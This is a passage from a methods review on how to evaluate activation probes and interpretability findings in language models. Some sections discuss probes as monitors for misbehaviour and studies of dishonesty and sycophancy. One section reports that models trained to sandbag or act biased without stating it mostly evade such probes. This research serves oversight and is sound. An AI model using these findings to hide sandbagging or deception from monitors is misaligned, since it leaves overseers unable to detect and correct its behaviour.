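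The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and five documents are too few to estimate $\rho$ with any confidence. A cautious researcher can compute an accuracy for each document and treat the five accuracies as the data. The resulting interval is wide, but it reflects the actual uncertainty.

Pseudoreplication means analysing dependent observations as if they were independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. Another 36 percent were suspect but gave too little information to be sure. Papers on probes also often omit the information needed to check for it, namely how many documents or prompts the test tokens came from. Grouped splits address a separate problem, dependence between the training set and the test set.

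### Rare categories

A balanced test set makes good use of scarce labels, because it measures the errors on each class about equally well. As in the earlier example of a filter for harmful prompts, it also hides how many flags will be wrong when the category is rare. If $\pi$ is the share of tokens that belong to the category, a flag is correct with probability

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

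A probe with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity has a precision of 95 percent on a balanced set, but 16 percent on text in which 1 percent of tokens belong to the category.

In the doubt example, the perfect score on 20 negative tokens is still compatible with a false-positive rate of 17 percent. If doubt occurs in 1 percent of tokens, precision could then be as low as about 5 percent. A precision of 90 percent with a sensitivity of 95 percent would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent. When a probe produces no false positives on $n$ negatives, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is roughly $3/n$, so the researcher would need about 2,800 negative tokens with no false positives to show a rate that low.

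Negative examples are often easy to collect, since most ordinary text contains none of the category. Positive examples of a rare category are harder to find, and even a large test set can contain few of them. Mendi and Bent evaluated several models on 400 moments in conversations. One model, trained to output the decision directly, missed 7.9 percent of the moments at which the assistant should have spoken. The published rates imply that there were only 38 such moments and that the model missed 3 of them, which gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate of about 2 to 21 percent.

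A model that always stayed silent would be about 87 percent accurate on the full dataset, so Mendi and Bent use macro-F1 instead of accuracy and report missed and unnecessary interventions separately.

### Training on a handful of positives

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) offers good evidence that a small training set can be enough to train a reliable probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim had in mind a future monitor for misbehaviour, whose builders have plenty of examples of normal conduct but only a few verified cases of misbehaviour.

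Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes on two tasks: separating spam from ordinary email with Gemma-2-9b, and separating honest from dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MASK, the benchmark that includes the secret service agent. Each training set had between 1 and 10 positive examples. Some sets had an equal number of negatives, while others had 1,750 for spam or 340 for MASK. They repeated the training with ten random shuffles of the data and scored every probe on a separate test set, half positive and half negative.

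Averaged over the five best kinds of probe, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for MASK. They also raised recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate by 9.3 points for spam and 3.4 for MASK. The gain in AUROC almost disappeared once the training set had 50 to 150 positives.

A mean-difference probe shows one likely reason. If a coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$ within each class, its contribution to the estimated direction has variance

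$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-} \right)$$

With five examples of each class, the noise variance is $0.4\sigma^2$. Raising the number of negatives to 1,750 cuts it to about $0.2\sigma^2$, and more negatives would barely reduce it further because nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the five positives. With 100 examples of each class, the variance is only $0.02\sigma^2$, and adding negatives can again remove nearly half of it.

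Artificial positives also helped a little. The researchers had gpt-4o-mini write new spam messages modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these messages helped about as much as doubling the real examples. Performance fell when the number of positives reached ten or twenty times the original, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated messages.

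This is consistent with the result about separability. A probe can fit any labelling of ten activations perfectly, so the training accuracy of these probes is uninformative. Tyagi and Heimersheim instead rely on a test set that contains many more positives than the training set. Their evidence supports the claim that a handful of positives, with many negatives, can be enough to find a useful direction for these tasks and models, but it is not a reason to trust a particular probe whose builder has only three positives and nothing left to test it on.

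The published figures average over ten shuffles, but someone with only three positive examples gets a single draw, which may be unusual. The researchers also chose tasks with enough positives for a proper test, and kept only items that the model itself could answer correctly. They describe spam as a relatively simple concept for modern models and warn that success with it does not guarantee success with complex misbehaviour. On a second dataset, of text messages, adding extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points.

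Reporting recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate was right because that figure, unlike balanced accuracy, carries over to rare categories. Even so, if a category occurs in 1 percent of cases, a probe that catches 80 percent of them at that false-positive rate would have a precision of only 45 percent.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) found that the number of training examples a probe needs varies greatly with the category. The study trained probes on 10 to 590 machine-written conversations and tested them on 14 sets totalling 6,462 conversations. For each learning curve, it estimated how many examples gave half of the eventual improvement. The median was 22 both for detecting high-stakes situations and for detecting harmful replies, but 164 for detecting whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

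The difference came mostly from how varied each category was. Whatever the category, 7 to 11 examples of one kind of conversation usually brought half of the improvement on that kind. Training on one kind of high-stakes situation transferred well to the others, while the different ways of failing to follow an instruction had much less in common. A handful of positive examples may therefore be enough if they resemble everything the probe has to catch, but nobody can tell whether they do from those examples alone.

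Checkervarty also used a separate development set of between 290 and 1,908 labelled conversations to decide when to stop training, so a probe trained on "10 examples" in this study used hundreds more labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim used no such set for their main results, so their study is the more realistic test of how probes perform when labelled examples are extremely scarce.

### How many labels to collect

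For a test set of independent tokens, the number of labels needed for a margin of error $E$ at 95 percent confidence is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

With an expected accuracy of 90 percent and a margin of 5 points, this gives 139. The requirement rises quickly for narrower margins.

| Expected accuracy | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
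| 90 percent | 139 | 385 | 865 |
| 95 percent | 73 | 203 | 457 |

The formula comes from solving the textbook approximate interval for $n$, so it is only a planning guide, and the final report should still give an exact interval. The sample sizes apply separately to each quantity being estimated. To measure sensitivity to within 5 points, a researcher needs about 139 positives. If the category makes up 1 percent of the text, finding that many in a random sample would mean labelling nearly 14,000 tokens. Measuring precision needs fewer labels, because the researcher can draw a random sample from the tokens that the probe flags.

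Comparing two probes on the same tokens takes a similar number of labels. Only tokens on which exactly one probe is right affect the difference in accuracy. If that happens on 10 percent of tokens, about 150 labels are enough to measure a gap of around 5 points to within 5 points, which is barely enough to tell it from zero.

Dependence between tokens from the same document multiplies all these figures. With ten tokens per document and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, a margin of 5 points at 90 percent accuracy requires about 515 labels from 52 documents. Labelling one token from each of 139 documents would give the same margin.

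## Whether the score comes from the model, the text or the probe

A probe can get a high score on a large, well-labelled test set without finding anything that the language model learned. The probe may have memorised which words go with which labels. The network may preserve the words in a form that a classifier can use, as it would even with random weights. The text may make the label so obvious that counting words works just as well. Each possibility needs its own baseline, because a probe that beats one may not beat another.

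### How much a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang ran their control task, in which every word has a fixed random label, on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had, using 39,832 training sentences. They drew the random labels in the same proportions as the real tags, so that always guessing the most common label would be about equally accurate on both tasks.

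| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels nearly as well as real tags, so much of its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags could come from memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random labels, so the larger probe had far more capacity than the task needed. Linear probes learned fewer of the random labels, but still 71 percent of them. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

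On a harder task, a more accurate probe was less selective than a simpler one. The probes had to find the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. The control task randomly linked each word to itself, the first word or the last word in the sentence. The more accurate probe, which had one hidden layer, scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 percent on the control. The simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0 percent on the real task and 82.4 percent on the control.

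Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to recognise, and that the probe uses this to guess the tag. They also trained a probe on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. It was almost as accurate as the probe on the second layer (96.3 percent), but its selectivity was only 20.6. They argue that the second-layer probe has less access to word identity, so it must reach similar accuracy by using something that training produced. This is reasonable but indirect, because selectivity also rises when a layer merely makes words harder to recognise.

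The control score has a ceiling because a probe can memorise labels only for words in its training data and has to guess the labels of other words. Training on fewer sentences lowers this ceiling and so raises selectivity for part-of-speech probes. Selectivities from training sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

Researchers usually defend linear probes as the cautious choice, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to use them. It proves that if two models produce the same output scores for every input, then under standard conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map, $h' = Ah + b$. A property that a probe can detect in one model should then be detectable in the other by a probe of the same kind. The only probe families with a limited number of parameters that meet this requirement are polynomials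 up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case. The exact result covers the final layer, but most researchers probe middle layers. The result also permits quadratic probes, and a simple one beat linear probes by 17 to 20 points of AUROC on a task about agreement between two tokens.

### Description length

Voita and Titov compute their description length, which charges a probe for both complexity and errors, in two ways. In the first, the online code, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels with no help from a probe, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block until the receiver has all the labels. The total cost is

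$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:\,t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:\,t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples, and $t_S$ is the size of the dataset. A label costs almost nothing if the probe predicted it confidently and a lot if the probe was confidently wrong.

Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and 45 possible tags. The first 100 labels take 549 bits to encode. If the property is easy to extract, the next 100 labels might take 1 bit each, the following 200 might take 0.4 bits each and the last 600 only 0.2, for a total of 849 bits. If the probe has to learn the property word by word, the same three groups might take 4, 2.5 and 1 bits per label, for a total of 2,049. With enough further training data, both probes could end up equally accurate. The 1,200-bit difference reflects how much more data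 the second probe needed to reach that accuracy.

The other version, the variational code, includes in the description length the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and more precise weights need more bits. Voita and Titov found that the two versions agreed and gave more stable results than accuracy did. Giving each word a random label produces a long description under either version, because nothing the probe learns about one word helps it predict another word's label. But a short description doesn't show where the information came from, because the description will also be short if the text reveals the label.

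### A control task for sparse autoencoder features

Bondielli and colleagues reused the control task in their 2026 study of parts of speech in SAE features. Their probe had an accuracy of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.78 with the real tags, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 with a random tag for each word. (The paper's text gives the macro F1 for the real tags as 0.97, but its table has 0.78, which fits the reported gap of 34 to 37 points.) They conclude that the probe does more than memorise words and that word identity plays a minor role.

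The first conclusion is sound, but another of their baselines undermines the second. They also trained a probe on the vectors at layer 0, before any attention, and it too reached 0.88 and 0.78. At that point in Llama-3-8B, a token's vector depends only on the token itself, so a probe can match the SAE probe without any information about the rest of the sentence.

The two results are compatible because training tends to place the vectors for nouns near those for other nouns, so a probe can often guess the tag of a word it has never seen. Random labels remove this advantage. The control therefore measures how well a probe can learn an arbitrary list, not how much of the real score comes from knowing which word is present. The probe on raw activations at layer 30 gives a better estimate of what context adds. It reached 0.92 and 0.84, a gain of 4 points of accuracy over the bare word, which the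 SAE features appear to have lost. The paper's main result, about how groups of features divide up the parts of speech, doesn't depend on this gain.

### What a network with random weights can do

The layer 0 baseline does not measure what the rest of the network contributes. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights is one way to find out.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how easily such a network yields a finding. The experimenters fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights, averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for signs of sentiment. Several components of the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5 percent level, and a simple probe scored above chance in cross-validation. Correcting for the number of correlations tested should remove the correlation result. The probe result is harder to remove, probably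 because random weights still give each word a consistent vector. The average therefore retains some information about which words occurred, and a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews.

The paper's remedy is a formal test. Researchers run the whole analysis on the trained network to get a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, and then on $B$ randomised networks to get scores $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

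$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If the trained network scores higher than all 100 random networks, $\hat{p}$ is 1/101, or just under 0.01. That meets a 5 percent threshold for one layer chosen in advance. Someone who tests all 12 layers of BERT and divides the threshold by 12 would need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

The experimenters applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

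- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers were moving away from them.
- **Part of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a rule that always gives the commonest tag.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open model. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer. The trained model's final layers were far above the random ones.

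The geography result holds up best. Much of the geographic information is already in the word vectors, but the trained layers keep it readable and improve it slightly, while random layers degrade it. The sentiment result shows that a probe can beat guessing by a large margin without providing any evidence about training. It doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment, because averaging over a whole sentence favours methods that work like word counting, and a random network is good at those.

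Randomising all of the model's weights tests whether training contributed to the probe's score at all, whereas randomising only the layers above the word vectors tests whether those layers' training contributed. A probe for geography could easily pass the first test because of the trained word vectors and fail the second.

### Feature descriptions on random networks

The same check raises doubts about SAE features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of each of 100 features from every SAE. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature.

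In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the randomised networks as for the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that such scores distinguished trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token received fresh random noise in place of its word vector every time it appeared. The descriptions for that control scored near chance, so the scoring method can detect meaningless features. Descriptions of a randomised network's features can still score well because those features often respond to one particular word, and "the word *station*" is an accurate description of such a feature.

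Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the networks. They took the passages that activate a feature most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in the randomised models. High entropy alone doesn't prove abstraction, because the noise control had high entropy at every layer. Features that respond to many different tokens and also have accurate descriptions are more convincing evidence, because they are hard to get from random weights.

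These results show that an average description score can't support the claim that an SAE has uncovered what a model learned. As Heap and colleagues say, the results don't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

### How much the text can explain

A network with random weights still preserves information about the words in its input, so comparing a probe on a trained model with a probe on a random one is partly a comparison with the text. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that activations can't contain more information about a label than the text they come from. When a probe beats a text classifier, either the classifier was too weak to use what was in the text, or it was given less text than the model. In the first case, the gap between their scores measures how much easier the model has made the label to extract, which is often what researchers want to know.

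How strong a text baseline should be depends on the purpose of the comparison. A classifier that counts words is enough to test whether a probe does more than detect vocabulary. A large language model trained on the same labels will often match the probe, but that shows little about the probed model, because the large model has also learned a great deal about language. Someone building a monitor should still compare the probe with the best text classifier that uses the same amount of compute, since they could use that classifier instead.

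This limit assumes that the model is fixed and that the text includes the model's whole input. It is not useful for labels about the model's own state. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the label "this model has learned that the sentence is true". One model may have learned it and another may not, even when both are given the same text. Across models, the text therefore carries no information about the label, while the activations may carry a lot. For a single fixed model, the label depends only on the text, so the limit still holds. But no ordinary text classifier can get near the limit, because predicting the label from the text alone would require reproducing what the model does with the text.

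Some labels describe the text, such as whether a sentence contains a noun, whether a prompt asks about weapons or whether a reply flatters the user. For these labels, a probe on activations can at most be more convenient than a text classifier. Probes may have an advantage over any text classifier when the label describes the model itself, such as whether it is hiding what it can do.

### An audit of compliance detectors

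Regulated companies have begun to use automatic detectors to check whether what a language model writes, or a case put to it, breaks a written rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested both activation probes and guard models (separate language models trained to flag violations). Their own probe was a mean-difference direction, in most experiments on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They required activations, $h$, to add information about the label, $Y$, beyond the surface features of the text, $S$, such as its vocabulary, sentiment and length:

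$$I(h; Y \mid S) > 0$$

This quantity cannot exceed $H(Y \mid S)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the surface features are known. If those features determine the label, the activations can't add any information about it, and the benchmark can't support a claim about the activations however well the probe does.

They therefore began with seven public benchmarks. For each, they trained a classifier on word counts, with no access to the rule. They also searched for the best layer for random directions, as they did for their probe, to measure how well the search alone could score. The figures are AUROCs.

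| Benchmark | Word counts | Probe | Random directions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | 0.576 | solvable from words |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.708 | solvable from words |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | 0.871 | 0.673 | solvable from words |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | 0.714 | solvable from words |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | 0.549 | borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | 0.603 | usable |
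| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | 0.530 | usable |

On four of the seven benchmarks, word counts did so well that Sadhu and colleagues consider those benchmarks unable to test a claim about rules. On IFEval, where word counts barely beat chance, the probe did little better. Even random directions reached 0.714 on OmniCompliance, so the two classes lie far enough apart that many directions partly separate them.

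OmniCompliance, which covers 20 areas of regulation, is a less obvious case because the probe beat word counts there. Sadhu and colleagues had committed in advance to a stricter test, in which the probe had to beat the best of several simple baselines by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 areas, but it did so in only 11. The best baseline in 14 of the 20 areas was a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews, with a mean AUROC of 0.914, apparently because descriptions of violations resemble negative reviews. An earlier version of the analysis had counted 13 areas, enough to pass, but a software filter had silently left out the sentiment baseline, and one further area had passed only because of a rounding error.

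Each OmniCompliance case has a rule, a scenario and an outcome, and the outcome can reveal the label, for example by stating that a company was "fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations". To test whether the probe relied on such statements, the outcome was removed from every case and the probe was refitted. Its mean AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952. The scenario also reveals the label, probably because its writer already knew how the case ended. Removing the most obvious clue to the label is therefore not enough, because the remaining text can contain others. All the later tests, including those in the table, use cases without the outcome.

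### Deleting the rule

A compliance detector should need the rule as well as the scenario. Keeping data for 400 days breaks a rule that requires deletion within 90 days, but may be legal under another. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe with the rule deleted, with shuffled rules and with rules from the wrong area of law. Its AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 in each of the other conditions, and it did not drop significantly in any of the 20 areas. With the rule but no scenario, the AUROC fell to 0.563, so the test could detect a change.

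Removing the rule text, which neither method needs, raised the word-count classifier's score from 0.896 to 0.931 and so reduced the probe's lead from 0.056 to 0.024.

This test alone doesn't prove that the probe ignores rules. In these benchmarks each scenario comes with its own rule, so the scenario is usually enough to predict the label. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built 200 sets of cases in which the label depends on both. Each set combines two rules with two scenarios, and the labels come from comparing numbers. For example, one rule might set a maximum of 90 days for keeping data and the other a minimum of 90 days, while one company kept data for 30 days and another for 400. Every rule and every scenario appears in one violation and one compliant case, so a classifier that uses only word counts scores exactly 0.500.

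The existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54. The best probe trained on these cases scored 0.670 and classified all four cases in a set correctly 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. A guard model designed to follow any policy it is given scored 0.535. In a separate test, that guard correctly cited the position of the governing clause more than 90 percent of the time, but replacing the violated rule with one that permitted the conduct changed its verdict in only 7 percent of cases.

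The failure may come partly from the activations. A language model also scored about 0.5 on these cases when it had to answer in a single token, but it scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step. If a model doesn't compare the numbers in one pass through the text, no probe on that pass will find the result. The 0.952 on OmniCompliance then measures how well activations separate texts that sound like violations from texts that don't, but provides almost no evidence about compliance with a particular rule.

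Sadhu and colleagues also tested the probe on kinds of data it had not been fitted to. They collected eleven datasets about compliance and safety, fitted one direction to ten and scored it on the eleventh. They repeated this until each dataset had been held out once. The mean AUROC was 0.728. A classifier based on word counts, trained and tested the same way, also averaged 0.728.

The probe and word counts tie on average because large differences on two datasets offset each other. On OmniCompliance the probe scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523, while on a set of legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and word counts 0.865. The probe would lead by 0.746 to 0.714 without the legal questions, and word counts would lead by 0.749 to 0.723 without OmniCompliance. The two methods evidently pick up different things, so the tie can't show that activations are redundant. It does rule out the claim that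 the probe generalises better than word counts on average across these datasets.

### Where activations beat word counts

Other studies find a clearer advantage for activations. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to identify which of ten emotions a short description of a situation expressed. The probe at the best layer, chosen by cross-validation on the training data, classified 63.6 percent of held-out descriptions correctly, compared with 54.6 percent for a text baseline and 10 percent for chance. The baseline used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. With 800 test descriptions, the 9-point gap is well outside sampling error.

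Word counts therefore account for most of the probe's gain over chance but not all of it. The rest can be explained by the language model's greater exposure to how words are used. For example, one description labelled "devastated" reads "Passing of my mother." A word-count classifier has to learn what such words imply from a few thousand examples, while the language model has learned it from vastly more text. A baseline that averaged the model's own word vectors would share some of this advantage. Bollepally and colleagues found that accuracy rose from the word vectors up to layer 11, so those layers add something beyond the meanings of single words. The probe for reasoning operations also beat its text baseline, but in that comparison the text classifier had less context as well.

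A probe's lead over a text classifier can also be very small. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) probed for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. A model is sycophantic when it gives up a correct or neutral position because the user objects. In Gemma-3-12B, the probes had AUROCs of 0.98 for facts and 0.93 for opinions, and a TF-IDF classifier on the responses reached 0.97 and 0.91. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes reached 0.91 and 0.92, and the TF-IDF classifier reached 0.88 and 0.84.

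Each test set had about 100 conversations, so an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. The differences for Gemma are therefore too small to interpret, even averaged over five random splits, while the 0.08 difference for opinions in Llama is more likely to be real. Word counts do well here because GPT-5 labelled the conversations from their text, and GPT-5-mini had cut each response down to the part that best showed whether the assistant had given in. Many sycophantic responses are therefore little more than a phrase like "You're absolutely right". Baez and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may rely partly on such surface cues. Without the text baseline, an AUROC of 0.98 would have looked like strong evidence of an internal representation of sycophancy.

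### Removing the evidence from the text

A text baseline shows that the words are sufficient for a score, but not that the probe uses them. A more direct test is to remove the words and measure the probe's score again. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (Boxo, Neelappa and Raval, 2025) applied this test to probes that detect sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions in the system prompt or statements in the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 10 to 30 points, depending on the setting.

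They also trained models to behave in these ways without ever putting it into words. On those models, the probes' AUROC was 0.57 for both bias and sandbagging, compared with 0.74 for bias and 0.94 for sandbagging on unfiltered text.

Sandbagging is a fact about the model, so activations could in principle reveal it better than any text classifier, but the probes barely beat chance, with an AUROC of 0.57. Part of the drop may occur because training a model to stay silent about its behaviour also changes its activations in other ways. The low AUROC also doesn't show that the information was missing from the activations. When some training examples announce the behaviour, fitting a probe will favour that easy signal over any subtler one. Still, the result is evidence against using a probe trained on openly stated behaviour to catch hidden behaviour. It also means that a monitor's AUROC on unfiltered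 text should not count as evidence that it can catch hidden behaviour.

### Models that describe activations in words

The same doubt applies to activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A user might give an oracle the activations from a few tokens of reasoning and ask what the model is uncertain about. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* calls the main difficulty "text inversion". Much of an oracle's training consists of identifying words near an activation's position. If the nearby text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered those words from the activations, without detecting any uncertainty.

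To test for this, the experimenters gave Qwen3-32B puzzles that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They found 54 neutral stretches of text, such as "That means we only need to", in its reasoning about the complete puzzles, and inserted the same tokens into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. The oracle therefore received activations from identical words in both cases, but Qwen3-32B had different information. The oracle gave the same answer about whether anything was missing in 53 of the 54 cases. It answered that something was missing in 59 percent of the complete puzzles.

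In another test, they changed an earlier reasoning step so that the model would go back and check its work for a different reason, but kept the tokens given to the oracle the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases. In all 8, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

An oracle, unlike an ordinary probe, is a capable language model, so it can also answer correctly from its own knowledge. In one experiment on politically censored topics, an oracle did at least as well without activations as with them. Oracles therefore need two text baselines: a language model that reads the same text, and the oracle without the activations.

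One experiment did show an oracle detecting something that the text did not reveal. The experimenters added a small "pirate" direction to the model's activations while it wrote. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read the output detected nothing unusual. Because the experimenters altered the activations directly, the activations could contain information that the text lacked. The case was artificial, though, and detecting an added direction is probably much easier than detecting a state that the model reached by itself.

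## What each kind of held-out test establishes

A held-out test set contains no examples that researchers used to build the probe, but its examples can still resemble the training data. A probe for doubt might score 96 percent on new sentences from its training documents, 90 percent on new documents from the same website and 60 percent on documents from another website. All three are held-out scores, but each supports a different claim.

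The table lists the common tests, roughly in order of how much a good score shows.

| Held-out test | Explanation it removes | Explanations it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The probe fitted chance details of single training examples | Near-copies, shared documents, wording, topic, source, the labeller's habits |
| Grouped split by document, prompt or word | The probe recognises a particular document, prompt or word | Vocabulary and style that run through the whole collection |
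| Unseen vocabulary or wording | The probe relies on certain cue words or sentence patterns | Topic, source, cues that survive rewording |
| New source or topic | The probe relies on peculiarities of one collection | Cues common to both sources, a shared labelling method |
| New annotators or an independent labelling scheme | The probe reproduces one labeller's habits | Mistakes that both labellers make |
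| Natural category frequencies | A balanced test set hid the false alarms | Later changes in the inputs, deliberate evasion |
| A later model or live deployment | The probe works only on one model or on prepared data | Inputs nobody has sent yet |

A probe or classifier that passes a test lower in the table may still fail one above it. Text from a new source may contain the same cue words as the old text, and reworded sentences may come from the same annotator. Researchers therefore have to pick tests that check the most plausible alternative explanations for their score.

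### Random and grouped splits

A good score on a random split is evidence that a probe will work on more examples from the same collection. This is worth checking because a probe can easily overfit when each activation has thousands of numbers. But the split can't show whether the probe is detecting the category or a cue that accompanies it throughout the collection.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether activations reveal how well evidence supports a medical claim. The study graded 20,611 claims on a four-level scale from high to very low and split them claim by claim into training, validation and test sets. Linear probes on 22 language models reached a median AUROC of 0.718. But almost all the "very low" claims came from one database of trial reports, while most of the "high" claims came from a list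 of medical practices that later trials overturned. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the source. Within a single source, the median AUROC was 0.599. A text classifier based on word and character counts reached 0.789 on the full collection, and adding activations didn't improve it for any of the 22 models.

A grouped split can remove more specific shortcuts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, then used seven groups to train the probes and choose the layer, and tested on the eighth.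 The probes reached AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on four models, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier. Recognising a familiar kind of prompt can't explain the probes' scores, but the writing style of the benchmark's authors still could, since all the prompts came from XSTest.

For properties of single words, researchers can split the data by word, so that all occurrences of "walk" are in either the training set or the test set. This prevents a part-of-speech probe from memorising the tag for "walk", although it may still predict the tag from training words with similar vectors.

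Another approach keeps the answer's wording fixed and changes its label. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use a deception test with 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. Both versions have the same question and answer, and only the background in the system prompt determines whether the answer is deceptive. Their probes receive activations from the answer alone, so the answer's wording can't explain a good score. The system prompt's wording still might explain it, because attention carries information from the prompt into the answer's activations.

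### Truth probes and negation

The best-known failure on new wording concerns probes for truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on activations to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements (recounted in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). A probe that had learned truth should classify "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as true. Marks and Tegmark, who had also trained truth probes, agreed that such failures suggest a probe has found something that only correlates with truth in its training data.

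They responded by building simpler and more varied datasets, with statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. On Llama-2 models, they found directions that transferred between topics and sentence forms. Some of that transfer is very hard to explain by wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained text classifiers on the same statements and tested them, without retraining, on the same targets. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the text classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish-English translations, no better than guessing. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same test for both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B.

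When trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the text classifier scored 0.00, presumably because a large first number tends to make a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. The 13B probe made almost the same mistake, scoring 0.07, and the 70B probe scored 0.55. Training on both comparisons stops number size from predicting truth, which may be why the probes trained on both transferred so much better.

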